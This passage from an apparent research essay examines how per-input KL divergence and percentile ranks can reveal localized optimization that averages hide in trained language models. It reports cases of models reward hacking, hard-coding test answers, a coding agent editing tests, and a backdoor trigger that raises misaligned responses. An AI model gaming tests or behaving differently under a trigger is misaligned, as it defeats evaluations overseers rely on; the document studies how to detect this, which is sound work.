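The effect was weaker for harmful behaviour. With the trigger, a model gave misaligned responses (in this test, broadly harmful ones) 15.7% of the time, compared with 4.5% under an ordinary assistant prompt. The untrained model gave such responses 4.3% of the time with the trigger. A prompt that only resembled the trigger produced a rate of 9.5%, so the behaviour didn't depend on the trigger's exact text. These rates come from the point in each run when misalignment with the trigger was highest, so they somewhat overstate the effect.

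Clarke and colleagues constructed the data deliberately and tested only two small language models and an image classifier. They also suggest, but did not test, a way that a trigger might appear by accident. Developers sometimes train one model on the outputs of several specialized models. If one of the specialized models had an unwanted trait, the new model might show it only in that specialized model's subject area, where a general evaluation could miss it.

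Behaviour like the German-speaking model's can add little to the average divergence. Suppose the original model would answer in German once in every 10,000 prompts that contain that name. Raising that rate to 72% requires a divergence of at least 6.0 nats on those prompts, by the inequality for behaviour rates given earlier. If one message in a thousand mentioned the name and the model matched the original on all other messages, the average divergence could be as low as 0.006 nats.

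### Localized divergence and localized maximizing

Divergence is localized when D(x) is much higher on a small share of inputs than on the rest. Maximizing is localized when the policy nearly always picks responses that rank near the top of what the reference would produce, by some stated score, but does so only on a small share of inputs.

A trigger can make a policy diverge on particular inputs even when the policy isn't maximizing anything. As in the earlier ten-response example, a policy that always gives one middling response can diverge as much as a maximizer. The model that answered in German learned to do so by imitating examples, not because German answers scored well in training.

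Reward hacking is closer to maximizing, since a hack is an attempt to get a high score. But the hacking rate doesn't measure percentile rank. Some attempts fail and may score worse than an honest effort. On a pass-or-fail task, every solution that passes has a percentile rank of 100%, whether it is a hack or an honest solution.

A high hacking rate doesn't establish a high divergence either. In METR's tests, o3 hacked in every run of one task, but METR's figures don't include how often the model did so before reinforcement learning. If it already hacked in half its runs, always hacking would require a divergence of at least 0.69 nats, a fairly small change to existing behavior. If it hacked once in 10,000 runs, always hacking would require at least 9.2 nats, roughly the extreme selection in the one-in-a-thousand example.

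When researchers do know both rates, they can calculate a minimum for the average divergence. The rates for the two DeepSeek models imply a divergence of at least 0.31 nats on the benchmark's tasks. For the model that Clarke and colleagues made misaligned, rates of 15.7% and 4.3% imply a minimum of only 0.10 nats on prompts with the trigger. The true divergence could be far higher in both cases, because the models may also differ in many ways unrelated to the behaviour being counted, such as style or length.

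Pooled rates also don't show how hard-coding is distributed within each category. GPT-5's 44.4% on nine ambiguous problems might mean that it had a 44% chance of hard-coding each one, or that it would always hard-code four of them and never the other five. Telling these apart takes repeated runs of the same problem rather than one attempt at each, so METR's repeated runs of a single RE-Bench task are better evidence of a high rate on one input than most of the category averages.

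These figures measure how often behaviours occurred, not KL divergence or percentile rank against a reference. To compute those for the same inputs, researchers would need scored responses from both the trained model and its reference, plus both models' token probabilities for the trained model's responses. Outsiders usually can't get the reference for a closed model like o3. But Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared open-weight models from before and after training, and anyone with enough computing power can run both on the same tasks.

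## Measuring divergence one input at a time

Anyone who can run both a trained model and its reference can estimate D(x) separately for every input in a test set. This may produce thousands of estimates, and the problem is to summarize them without hiding the few large ones in an average.

### Four summaries of D(x)

One option is to report quantiles of D(x), such as the 99th percentile, the value that D(x) does not exceed for 99% of inputs. A second is the maximum D(x) in the set. A third is the tail mean, the average of D(x) over the most divergent inputs, say the top 1%. A fourth is the share of the total divergence that comes from those inputs.

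The table applies these summaries to three policies. The first makes the same mild shift on every input. The second is the 1% example, which behaves like best-of-1,000 on 100 of 10,000 inputs. The third behaves the same way on those 100 inputs but also has a divergence of 2 nats on each of the others.

| Summary of D(x) | Same mild shift everywhere | 1% example | 1% example with 2 nats elsewhere |
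|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.059 nats | 0.059 nats | 2.04 nats |
| Median | 0.059 nats | 0 | 2 nats |
| 99th percentile | 0.059 nats | 0 | 2 nats |
| 99.5th percentile | 0.059 nats | 5.91 nats | 5.91 nats |
| Maximum | 0.059 nats | 5.91 nats | 5.91 nats |
| Mean of the top 5% | 0.059 nats | 1.18 nats | 2.78 nats |
| Mean of the top 1% | 0.059 nats | 5.91 nats | 5.91 nats |
| Share from the top 1% | 1% | 100% | 2.9% |

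The 1% example looks closer to the reference than the mild shift does if we compare their medians or 99th percentiles. The affected inputs make up exactly 1% of the set, so the 99th percentile falls just below them. A percentile can't reveal high divergence that affects a smaller share of inputs than the share above it. In the earlier example with an exploit on one input in a thousand, even the 99.5th percentile is only 0.005 nats, although the maximum is 9.2.

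The maximum doesn't have this blind spot, but it depends on a single input and tends to rise as researchers test more inputs, so maxima from test sets of different sizes aren't comparable. The tail mean is steadier and still responds to inputs rarer than its cutoff. For the one-in-a-thousand exploit, the mean divergence of the top 1% of inputs is 0.92 nats, about 65 times the overall average.

The share from the top 1% equals 0.01 times the tail mean, divided by the average, so it depends heavily on the other inputs. It falls from 100% to 2.9% when the other inputs have 2 nats each, though the policy is just as extreme on the affected ones. Large differences among ordinary inputs can keep all four summaries from revealing the affected inputs. If 5% of inputs have 10 nats each because they need very long replies, the affected inputs, at 5.91 nats, won't be in the top 1%. Researchers can partly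 correct for this by computing the summaries separately for replies of similar length or for similar tasks.

### The maximum and the mean in TRPO

The choice between a maximum and an average predates language-model training. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) introduced the TRPO algorithm in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* and used it to train simulated robots and play Atari games. TRPO improves a policy through many small updates and limits the KL divergence between each policy and the previous one. The policy's inputs are states, such as the position and speed of a robot's joints.

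Schulman and colleagues' theory guarantees that an update improves the policy if the estimated gain exceeds a penalty of C times the *maximum* KL over all states. Here C = 4εγ/(1 − γ)², where ε is the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much future rewards count. At γ = 0.99, C is about 40,000 times ε, so updates would have to be tiny to keep the guarantee. They therefore replaced the penalty with a fixed limit on the KL. Limiting the KL at every state would have created too many constraints to solve, so they limited its average over the states that the old policy visited. In the robot experiments, the limit was 0.01 nats.

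Schulman and colleagues also tested a limit on the maximum divergence, but could do so only on cart-pole, a task that involves balancing a pole on a moving cart. This version learned somewhat more slowly, which they attributed to its stricter limit. They concluded that limiting the average has a similar effect to limiting the maximum.

The comparison is reasonable evidence that the average was good enough for learning cart-pole. It doesn't show that the divergence was similar in every state, because the researchers compared total reward, not the largest KL each version reached. An average of 0.01 nats would have allowed 10 nats in one visited state out of a thousand. The policy was also linear with six parameters, so it could not easily change much in a few states while staying the same in the rest. A large language model is much more flexible. TRPO also measures each update from the previous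 policy, so many small updates could add up to a large change from the original one.

*Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (Achiam, 2016) later gave the average some theoretical support by proving a guarantee of improvement that uses the average divergence over states, measured by total variation distance, instead of the maximum. The penalty in this guarantee still contains a maximum, because it multiplies the average divergence by the largest expected advantage or disadvantage of the new policy's actions in any one state. So the average is enough to protect the expected return if nothing very good or bad can happen in a single state. If one rare state can be disastrous, the penalty becomes large, and the guarantee may allow almost no change. The guarantee also covers only total return, so a policy can satisfy it while behaving very differently in a few states.

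The same issue has returned with language models. During reinforcement learning, the copy of a model that generates responses often differs slightly from the copy that training updates, because the two run on different software. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) bounds the resulting error using the largest per-token KL between the copies. It also proves that no limit on the average KL can bound this maximum, since the copies may differ only in a very rare context.

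Li, Liu and colleagues discard a whole response from training if the KL at any token exceeds a threshold. On mathematics problems with the open model Qwen3-8B, training stayed stable with a threshold of 0.05 nats on the largest KL at any token, and also with a threshold of 0.001 nats on the response's average KL. Looser thresholds of 0.1 on the maximum and 0.002 on the average each failed alone but worked together. They explain that the maximum catches outliers while the average limits accumulated drift, which is a good reason to report both. The maximum over tokens has the same weakness as a maximum over inputs, because longer responses have more tokens that might exceed the threshold.

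### A limit for every input

Training could also limit D(x) on each input directly. With a limit on the average, D(x) can be large on a few exploitable inputs if it is small on the others. Zhang and colleagues prevent this by limiting divergence on every prompt.

In the one-in-a-thousand example, a limit of 0.1 nats on each input would cut the policy's use of the exploit on the affected inputs from 99.7% to at most about 2.3%. But the same limit would restrict useful learning. If the reference answers a question correctly half the time, a policy within the limit can answer it correctly at most about 72% of the time.

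A uniform limit is also stricter on some inputs than on others. With a limit of 3 nats, a policy can always choose a top-scoring response if the reference chooses one 10% of the time, but not if the reference chooses one only once in 10,000 times. Zhang and colleagues prove that always choosing a top-scoring response requires the same divergence when the limit is on Rényi divergence.

Best-of-n sampling limits the divergence on every input. Zhang and colleagues show that if n is at most e^ε, the Rényi divergence on each prompt is at most ε. Choosing n = 7 or less therefore keeps the divergence on every prompt below 2 nats, without measuring it. This bound applies to selecting among the reference model's responses, not to a policy whose parameters have changed.

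Several training methods go part of the way:

- *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyses its objectives one prompt at a time, but a penalty that splits by prompt still doesn't cap the divergence on any of them.
- *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives each response a running budget. Its limit on each token depends on the token's position and tightens as the average divergence of the text so far nears a threshold. The method blocks only updates that would move the policy further from the one that generated the response, so it doesn't limit the total distance from the original model.
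- Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, leave the model's parameters alone and adjust its internal activations separately for each prompt. Their objective approximates a KL penalty on that prompt, so one prompt can't use another's allowance, but it sets a price rather than a cap.

In the teacher experiment by Cohen and colleagues, each conversation had a fixed KL limit, which is the closest example of a true per-input budget. The teacher still fell silent, so such a budget helps only if it is small enough to exclude the behaviour developers want to prevent.

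For large-scale training, no method seems to guarantee a small D(x) on every prompt. Developers could check the prompts they train on, but the same parameters also determine what the model does on prompts nobody checked.

### Other divergences on the 1% example

Changing the divergence can make the affected inputs visible even in an average. One alternative is to swap the two distributions in the KL, so that the log ratio compares the reference with the policy and the average is over the reference's responses. For best-of-n without ties, this gives

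(n − 1) − ln n,

or about 992 nats for best-of-1,000. The figure is so large because best-of-1,000 almost never gives an ordinary response. It would give a response from the lower half of the reference's range only if all 1,000 draws fell there, which has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰¹.

Chi-squared divergence measures something closer to D(x). Like the order-2 Rényi divergence described earlier, it averages the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference's over the policy's responses, but it then subtracts 1 instead of taking the logarithm. For best-of-n, the result is

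n²/(2n − 1) − 1,

or about 499 for best-of-1,000.

The table also includes a variant of the 1% example. On affected inputs, this variant draws from the reference 1% of the time and uses best-of-1,000 the other 99%.

| Divergence | Affected input | Average over all inputs | Affected input, 1% reference mixed in | Average, 1% reference mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D(x) | 5.91 nats | 0.059 nats | 5.79 nats | 0.058 nats |
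| KL with the distributions swapped | 992 nats | 9.9 nats | 4.5 nats | 0.045 nats |
| Chi-squared | 499 | 5.0 | 489 | 4.9 |

The swapped KL drops sharply after a change that users would barely notice. The mixed policy gives every response at least 1% of its reference probability, so the log ratio can't exceed ln 100, about 4.6 nats. The swapped KL detects responses the policy has stopped giving well, but it can miss a policy that chooses extreme responses nearly all the time and still gives the ordinary ones occasionally.

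The swapped KL is also poor at detecting responses that the policy adds but rarely gives. The earlier policy raised a response's probability from one in a billion to one in a thousand on a given input. The swapped KL on that input is only 0.001 nats, because the policy gives all the other responses almost as often as before. Chi-squared for the same change is about 1,000.

But a high average of either measure doesn't prove that the divergence is concentrated. Best-of-12 on every input has an average chi-squared of 5.3, slightly above the 5.0 of the 1% example. Small changes throughout a long response can also produce a very large chi-squared, because probability ratios multiply across tokens. If each of 1,000 tokens independently has a chi-squared of 0.01, the whole response has a chi-squared of about 21,000 but a KL of only about 5 nats. Chi-squared is therefore useful as a warning, but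 researchers still have to examine the inputs separately to find the cause.

### Chi-squared as a limit on reward error

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that KL is too weak a penalty when the reward model has learned only from the reference's responses. Chi-squared measures how well those responses cover what the policy now does. The average probability ratio, which they call the coverage coefficient, is 1 for a policy identical to the reference and about 500 for best-of-1,000. (Their definition of chi-squared includes a factor of one half, so they would give the divergence as about 250.)

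If the reward model has a root-mean-square error of e on the reference's responses, its average error on the policy's responses is at most e times the square root of the coverage coefficient. For best-of-1,000, that square root is about 22, so a reward model with an error of 0.05 on the reference's responses could be wrong by more than 1 on average on the selected ones. D(x) alone doesn't limit the error this way, because very rare responses with huge ratios may add little to D(x).

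Huang and colleagues combine chi-squared with KL by changing one line of DPO, a common method for training directly on people's preferences. When rewards lie between 0 and R, the best policy under the KL penalty can make a response up to roughly exp(R/β) times more likely. Under the combined penalty, the limit is roughly 1 + R/β for every response to every prompt. At R = 1 and β = 0.1, the two limits are about 22,000 and 11.

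This makes a large difference for an exploit that appears in one of every 10,000 reference responses and scores 1 when everything else scores 0. With β = 0.1, the best policy under KL uses the exploit 69% of the time, as in the earlier example, while the best policy under the combined penalty uses it about 0.09% of the time. However, the combined penalty would hold back a rare correct answer just as strongly. The limit also describes the exact optimum, which a trained network may not reach.

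Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, approach the problem through the correlation between the training score and the true reward. They assume that the two have a correlation of r on the states and actions that a base policy visits. Measuring each gain in standard deviations under that policy, they prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [score gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)].

In a single-turn chat, χ² is the chi-squared for whole responses, averaged over prompts, and it can differ greatly between policies with the same average KL. Take r = 0.9 and two policies with an average KL of 0.059 nats. The first chooses between two equally likely responses on every input and gives the better-scoring one 67% of the time. Its score gain is 0.34 standard deviations and its chi-squared is 0.12, so the theorem guarantees a true gain of about 0.21. The second is the 1% example. If scores follow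 the same normal distribution on every input, its score gain is only about 0.03 standard deviations and the subtracted term is 0.97, so the theorem can't rule out a large loss.

For agents that act over many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues apply chi-squared divergence to how often the policy visits each state, not just to its choice of action in each one. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy can give slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step. Its actions look similar, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range, and comparing the visited states reveals this. They couldn't calculate this divergence directly, so they estimated it by training a second network to tell the two policies' states apart.

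With the best penalty strength for each method, a chi-squared penalty on actions left the diabetes policy slightly worse than the base policy, with a true reward of −74,800 against −72,600. Applying chi-squared to visited states and actions raised the reward to −47,600, and KL on the same states and actions did nearly as well, at −48,900. Including visited states mattered much more here than the choice of divergence. In the language-model test, where measuring divergence on actions alone is equivalent, chi-squared reached 16.94 and KL 16.81, compared with 16.37 for the base policy. The gap between chi-squared and KL is small, less than the 0.27 by which KL's results varied between runs. In a pandemic simulation, however, KL on visited states gave the best result.

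### Estimating D(x)

The basic estimate of D(x), the mean log ratio over sampled responses, is correct on average. But the log ratio can vary a lot between responses, and the estimate can even be negative, although D(x) can't. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) describes a way to reduce this noise without sampling more text. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, so the method can calculate the exact KL at each position instead of using the log ratio for only the sampled token. It then adds up these values along the response. The sum has the same expected value, is never negative, and varies no more than the basic estimate.

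They tested it on a small model, GPT-2, after fine-tuning it to write positive film reviews. Averaged over 512 prompts, the KL was 6.76 nats. With one response per prompt, the basic estimate had a standard deviation of 0.16 nats and the exact sums had 0.11. These standard deviations appear to be for the average over all the prompts. If so, and if the errors are independent, a typical standard deviation for one prompt is √512 times larger, about 3.6 nats for the basic estimate and 2.5 for the exact sums. An estimate can therefore be precise for the average and nearly useless for D(x) on a particular input. Reducing the standard deviation for one prompt to 1 nat would take about 13 responses with the basic estimate and 6 with the exact sums.

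The noise also differs between prompts. A popular alternative adds a correction term that keeps every estimate above zero. In the same test, it gave an average of 6.28 nats instead of 6.76, with a standard deviation of 2.54, and it was especially unstable on neutral and negative prompts. On those prompts, the original model often wrote negative reviews, which the new model almost never did. When the new model did write one, the correction term became enormous. An input could therefore have the highest estimated D(x) simply because its estimate was the least reliable.

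The exact sums remove only the noise from choosing the next token. Their result still depends on the preceding text, which the policy must generate if the sums are to estimate D(x). Researchers can save work by generating text from the reference once and reusing it for every policy they test, but this can miss changes that occur only after an unusual choice. The earlier coding agent always edits the test, which the reference does 1% of the time. If the agent then always makes another choice that the reference would make 1% of the time at that point, this adds a second 4.6 nats. The total is 9.2 nats on the policy's own text but about 4.65 nats on the reference's text, because only 1% of the reference's samples reach the second choice.

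Entesari and colleagues use the reference's text to save computation, and they bound the error this causes. The error is small when steering has changed the earlier tokens only slightly, but they offer no guarantee for large changes. The shortcut is therefore least reliable on the rare inputs where optimization is strong.

Even when each estimate is unbiased, the largest one tends to be too high. Suppose that all 10,000 inputs have a true D(x) of 2 nats and that each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 nat. The largest estimate will typically be about 5.85 nats, close to the 5.91 nats of best-of-1,000, and the estimated mean of the top 1% will be about 4.7 nats. Someone relying on these figures would wrongly conclude that the divergence was concentrated on a few inputs.

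The remedy is to use the first estimates only to choose inputs, then sample new responses for those inputs and report estimates computed only from the new responses. In this example, the new estimates would fall to around 2 nats, whereas the estimate for an input with a true D(x) of 5.91 would stay near 5.91. The second round should include more than the few highest inputs, because noise can also lower the rank of a truly divergent input.

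### High divergence without extreme choices

A high D(x) may have a harmless explanation even after fresh samples have confirmed it. Suppose medical questions make up 1% of inputs, and the policy opens every answer to them with a disclaimer that the reference uses once in about 370 answers. If the policy otherwise copies the reference, D(x) is 5.91 nats on these questions and zero elsewhere. Every summary in the first table would match those for the 1% example, although the medical advice hasn't changed.

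The GPT-2 model trained for a cheerful tone averaged 6.76 nats over ordinary prompts, which is also more than the 5.91 nats of best-of-1,000. Changes in length, formatting or word choice can likewise produce a high D(x).

Per-token figures can help explain an input's divergence. In the disclaimer example, nearly all of the divergence would come from the first few words, and anyone reading the answers would see why. But an exploit can begin with a single ordinary-looking token, so an early spike doesn't prove a change is harmless. To find out whether the policy is choosing unusually high-scoring responses, researchers have to score its responses and find their percentile ranks among the reference's responses to the same input.

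## Percentile profiles across inputs

*Measuring Optimization Power* proposes measuring any agent's optimization by the share of all possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one it achieved, where a smaller share means stronger optimization. Percentile rank resembles this measure. For a trained language model, the reference model's responses to the same input can stand in for the possible outcomes.

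### Ranking the responses

Researchers can build a percentile profile in five steps:

1. Fix a scoring function, such as the reward model used in training or a separate judge.
2. Draw m responses to each input from the reference and score them.
3. Draw several responses to the same input from the policy, with the same sampling settings, and score those too.
4. For each policy response, count the reference responses that score lower. That count divided by m is the estimated rank, on a scale from 0 to 1.
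5. Keep the ranks grouped by input.

Ranks are easier to compare across inputs than raw scores. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun et al., 2024) scored 100 reference responses to each of 10 prompts with a reward model trained on helpfulness, and found that the same score could correspond to different ranks on different prompts. Rescaling the scores without changing their order also leaves the ranks unchanged.

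If training changed nothing on an input, the policy's response is one more draw from the reference, and its rank among the m reference responses is uniformly distributed over the m + 1 possible places. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, use the same fact to test statistical software. They plot a histogram of ranks, which should be flat if the software works, and its slope or curvature indicates what has gone wrong.

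Tied scores make the reference's ranks non-uniform. Suppose a program marks answers right or wrong and the reference is right half the time. If ties count as lower scores, wrong answers get a rank of 0.5 and right answers get 1, so the reference's mean rank is 0.75 instead of 0.5. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022) fix this in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* by breaking ties at random. They count the draws that score lower, then add a random whole number between zero and the number of ties. Right answers then get ranks spread over the upper half of the scale and wrong answers over the lower half, which brings the reference's mean rank back to 0.5.

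### Averaged ranks

Best-of-n has an expected rank of n/(n + 1) when there are no ties. Beirami and colleagues give a simple reason. Draw n + 1 responses from the reference, let best-of-n choose among n of them, and compare its choice with the one left over. The leftover response wins only if it is the best of all n + 1, which happens one time in n + 1. (Ties can only lower the expected rank, if each tie counts as half a win.)

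In the 1% example, the affected inputs therefore have a mean rank of 1,000/1,001, or 0.999. The other 9,900 inputs have a mean rank of 0.5, so the mean over all inputs is only 0.505. By the earlier best-of-n formula, the policies below all have an average divergence of 0.059 nats.

| Policy on the affected inputs | Affected inputs out of 10,000 | Mean rank on those inputs | Mean rank over all inputs |
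|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-60,000 | 59 | 0.99998 | 0.503 |
| Best-of-1,000 (the 1% example) | 100 | 0.999 | 0.505 |
| Best-of-10 | 421 | 0.909 | 0.517 |
| Best-of-2 | 3,059 | 0.667 | 0.551 |

The mean rank gets closer to the reference's 0.5 as selection becomes more extreme and concentrated on fewer inputs. No rank can exceed 1, so if a share s of inputs is affected, the mean can rise by at most s/2. In the 1% example, it can rise by at most 0.005, while chance alone moves it by about 0.003 (one standard deviation) with one response per input. A reader who saw only the mean rank would be more likely to miss the 1% example than the policy that uses best-of-2 on 31% of inputs.

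Many papers report this average as a win rate, the share of comparisons in which the policy's response beats one from the reference (with ties counted as half). Beirami and colleagues prove that the mean rank equals the win rate. The 1% example would have a win rate of 50.5%, which most people would take to mean that training had done almost nothing.

A histogram of all the ranks together is more informative than their mean. In the 1% example, about 2% of responses rank in the top 1%, twice as many as expected by chance. However, a policy that behaved like best-of-1,000 on a random 1% of its responses to every input, and like the reference otherwise, would have the same combined histogram. The two policies differ only when the ranks are grouped by input, because the 1% example's extra high ranks all fall on the same 100 inputs.

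### Profiles to expect

A policy that maximizes locally has flat profiles on most inputs and a spike at the top on a few, while a mild optimizer has a gentle slope on every input. With best-of-2, for example, ranks near the top are twice as common as under the reference, and ranks near the bottom almost disappear. A few draws from any single input would not look unusual, but the slope would be obvious in the combined histogram.

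A satisficer's profile depends on how it sets its threshold. Beirami and colleagues analyse a procedure that redraws from the reference until a response reaches a fixed score. If a share w of the reference's responses reach that score, the procedure's ranks are spread evenly over the top w of the scale, with a mean of 1 − w/2. On an easy input where 90% of responses reach it, the mean rank is 0.55 and the profile is almost flat. On a hard input where only one response in 1,000 reaches it, the mean rank is 0.9995, slightly higher than best-of-1,000's.

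So a satisficer with a fixed standard can look just like a local maximizer on hard inputs. Raw scores help distinguish them, because the satisficer's lowest scores should be close to the same threshold on every input, while a maximizer's should exceed that threshold wherever better responses are available.

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer avoids this ambiguity. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) announced it as a safer alternative to maximizers. A quantilizer chooses at random from a fixed top share of the options, such as the top 10%, so the ranks it chooses from start at the same point on every input, however hard the input is. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) takes an intermediate approach, using a threshold reward. The best threshold depends on the prompt and has to be estimated from the base model's responses. A policy trained on this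 reward should have a step in its profile, but at a different rank on each prompt.

Seeing such shapes on a single input takes many responses. Talts and colleagues recommend about 20 observations per histogram bar, so ten bars would take around 200 policy responses to that input. Detecting a spike at the very top takes far fewer responses.

### Resolution and lucky responses

With m reference responses, a response can rank in only m + 1 places, so the finest possible distinction is 1/(m + 1). If m = 99, a response that beats every reference response has an estimated rank of 1, but it may not be exceptional. A response with a true rank of 0.98 would also beat all 99 about 14% of the time.

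Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, warn about the same mistake in genetics. If b of the m random comparisons are at least as extreme as the observed result, they recommend reporting (b + 1)/(m + 1), which is never zero, instead of b/m. In their example, a researcher tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 random comparisons each. Even if no gene has a real effect, about 30 will get a p-value of exactly zero, and no later correction for multiple tests can remove them. By their formula, a response that beats 99 out of 99 references belongs in the top 1%, and we can't be more precise than that.

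Some responses will also rank high by chance. If the policy is identical to the reference and gives one response to each of 10,000 inputs, about 100 responses will rank above 0.99. In the 1% example, about 99 such responses would come from the 9,900 unaffected inputs and about 100 from the affected inputs, so roughly half of the inputs with responses above 0.99 would be false alarms.

Sampling several responses to each input helps distinguish affected inputs from unaffected ones. Three independent responses to an unaffected input all rank above 0.99 with a probability of one in a million, so the expected number of times this happens across 10,000 unaffected inputs is 0.01. On an affected input, all three responses almost always rank above 0.99.

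That calculation assumes either that the ranks are exact or that each policy response is compared with a new set of reference responses. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) points out that ranks are not independent when they share a comparison set. If the 99 reference responses to an input happen to be poor, all three policy responses look better than they should. The table gives the expected numbers for the 1% example when the three responses share one set of references.

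| Requirement for each response | Unaffected inputs that pass with one response | Unaffected inputs that pass with three | Affected inputs (of 100) that pass with three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beats all 16 references | 582 | 10 | 97 |
| Beats all 99 references | 99 | 0.06 | 84 |
| Beats at least 990 of 999 references | 99 | 0.01 | 99.7 |

Sharing 99 references makes false alarms about six times as common as with exact ranks, though still very rare. The larger problem is that the test misses 16 affected inputs, because even a best-of-1,000 response sometimes scores lower than the best of 99 ordinary responses.

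Drawing 999 reference responses for each of the 10,000 inputs would take about 10 million responses. Researchers can instead start with 99 references and one policy response per input, and keep the inputs where the policy's response beats all 99. That should leave about 190 inputs, 91 of them affected. They can then draw three new policy responses and 999 new references for each of those inputs. This takes about 1.2 million reference responses in total, but the first step would miss nine affected inputs.

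More references are also needed to judge how extreme the selection is. With 99 references, best-of-1,000 beats all of them 91% of the time and best-of-60,000 does so 99.8% of the time, a difference that would be hard to detect with only a few responses. With 999 references, the figures are 50% and 98%.

### Training on ranks

Several training methods already rank each response among reference responses to the same prompt, but they use the rank to improve rewards, not to audit finished policies.

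*InfAlign* (Balashankar and colleagues) is for models whose users will draw several responses and keep the best, or whose attackers will draw several and use the worst. It replaces each score with its rank among 100 reference responses, then transforms the rank to suit how people will sample from the model. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) trains a policy to imitate best-of-n so that users get a similar result from a single response. It estimates ranks from 16 reference responses per prompt during training.

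Sessa and colleagues also plot the logarithm of the rank, averaged over a batch. A localized change is no easier to see in this average, which is −1 for the reference, −0.99 for the 1% example and −0.85 for best-of-2 on 31% of inputs. They note that using the log rank as a reward encourages a policy to avoid bad responses more than to find outstanding ones.

In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) use ranks to avoid estimating Z(x), the rescaling factor in the best policy's formula. Z(x) is very hard to estimate when a few rare responses have high scores. For normally distributed scores and β = 0.1, they calculate that a reasonable estimate would take about 10⁴⁰ samples. Ranks are uniformly distributed under the reference, so using them gives Z(x) a simple exact formula that is the same for every prompt.

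The training runs used between 1 and 20 reference responses per prompt, and some of the best runs used only one. A rank based on one reference can only be 0 or 1, which would be useless for auditing that prompt. Training can tolerate this noise because it combines information from many prompts. When the training responses came from a stronger model, extra references hardly helped, because those responses already lay in the sparse upper tail of the reference model's scores, which is the region an audit for extreme choices needs to measure.

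In theory, training on ranks should also weaken localized pressure. In the earlier one-in-a-thousand example, the reference gave an exploit once in 10,000 responses, and the best policy used it 99.7% of the time because its score was so high. If the reward is the rank, the exploit's reward is at most 1, barely more than an ordinary good response gets. At β = 0.1, the best policy makes no response more than about ten times likelier than it was under the reference, so it would use the exploit about 0.1% of the time. At β = 0.003, which Matrenok and colleagues also tried, it would do so about 3% of the time.

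Without ties, the best policy for a rank reward has the same profile and the same D(x) on every input, about 1.3 nats at β = 0.1. An input with a different profile or D(x) would be a sign that training had missed this optimum. Balashankar and colleagues report that using ranks reduced reward hacking in their experiments. But a trained network may be far from the optimum on rare inputs, and no one seems to have published a trained policy's ranks for each input.

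An uneven profile can also be intentional. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* studies models that become more reliable on problems they can already solve but make little progress on harder ones. It analyses training for pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. With a KL penalty, this training is equivalent to multiplying the reward on each prompt by k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹, where p is the best policy's success rate on that prompt. If k = 4, a success is weighted about 730 times as heavily on a prompt where p is 10% as on one where p is 90%. A policy trained this way should have much steeper profiles on hard prompts, even if there is nothing to exploit.

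### Reading ranks with D(x)

A response's rank depends on the scoring function, so a response in the top 0.1% under a flawed reward model may seem ordinary to a person. The rank also depends on the reference model, since a hack can't rank as exceptional if the reference model already hacks half the time.

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) gives a bound on how much the choice of scoring function can change the mean rank. If two scoring functions disagree about the order of 5% of pairs of reference responses, switching between them can change the mean rank of best-of-2 by at most 0.1. For best-of-1,000, the bound is above 1, so it doesn't constrain the change at all. A high rank is therefore least trustworthy where selection is strongest, and it is worth repeating the ranking there with a second scoring function.

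Ranks show whether a change favoured high scores, which D(x) alone can't. Together they give four combinations:

| | Ranks spread evenly | Ranks consistently near the top |
|---|---|---|
| Low D(x) | Little change from the reference | Probably luck, ties or a measurement error |
| High D(x) | A large change unrelated to this score | Strong selection for this score, or a change the score happens to favour |

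A high D(x) with evenly spread ranks is consistent with the earlier policy that opened its medical answers with a disclaimer. If the scoring function ignores disclaimers, the policy's ranks have the same distribution as the reference's. The policy could still be maximizing something else, so evenly spread ranks rule out optimization only for the score used to compute them.

If the scoring function gives higher scores to responses with disclaimers, the same policy has both high D(x) and high ranks. Only one reference response in 370 contains the disclaimer, so nearly every policy response could rank near the top, even though the advice is no different. The affected inputs in the 1% example would also show this combination. It is the one most worth investigating, but someone still has to read the responses to find out what the policy is selecting.

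The size of D(x) adds some information once the policy's outputs outrank every reference. A policy that always lands in the top 1% must have a D(x) of at least 4.6 nats. If its D(x) is 50 nats, the rest could come from much finer selection within that 1% or from unrelated changes in wording, and a comparison with 99 references can't show which.

An input with low D(x) should rarely have consistently high ranks. When D(x) is 0.1 nats, the policy's mean rank on that input can be at most about 0.63, whatever the scoring function. If an input still seems to exceed this limit after enough new draws to rule out chance, the most likely causes are ties counted as wins, different sampling settings for the two models, or a poor estimate of D(x).

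A low D(x) with evenly spread ranks is reassuring about the policy's usual behaviour on that input, but not about its rarest responses, such as the extreme one described earlier that appeared only once in 1,000 samples.

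## What random sampling can and cannot reveal

D(x) and percentile ranks can expose an affected input only if somebody tests that input. If a share s of inputs is affected and researchers draw N inputs at random, the chance that they draw none of the affected ones is

(1 − s)^N.

In the 1% example, a random sample of 200 inputs will include no affected inputs 13% of the time. To have a 95% chance of drawing at least one, a tester needs about 3/s inputs, where s is the fraction of inputs affected.

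| Share of inputs affected | Inputs for a 50% chance of drawing one | For a 95% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 300 | 460 |
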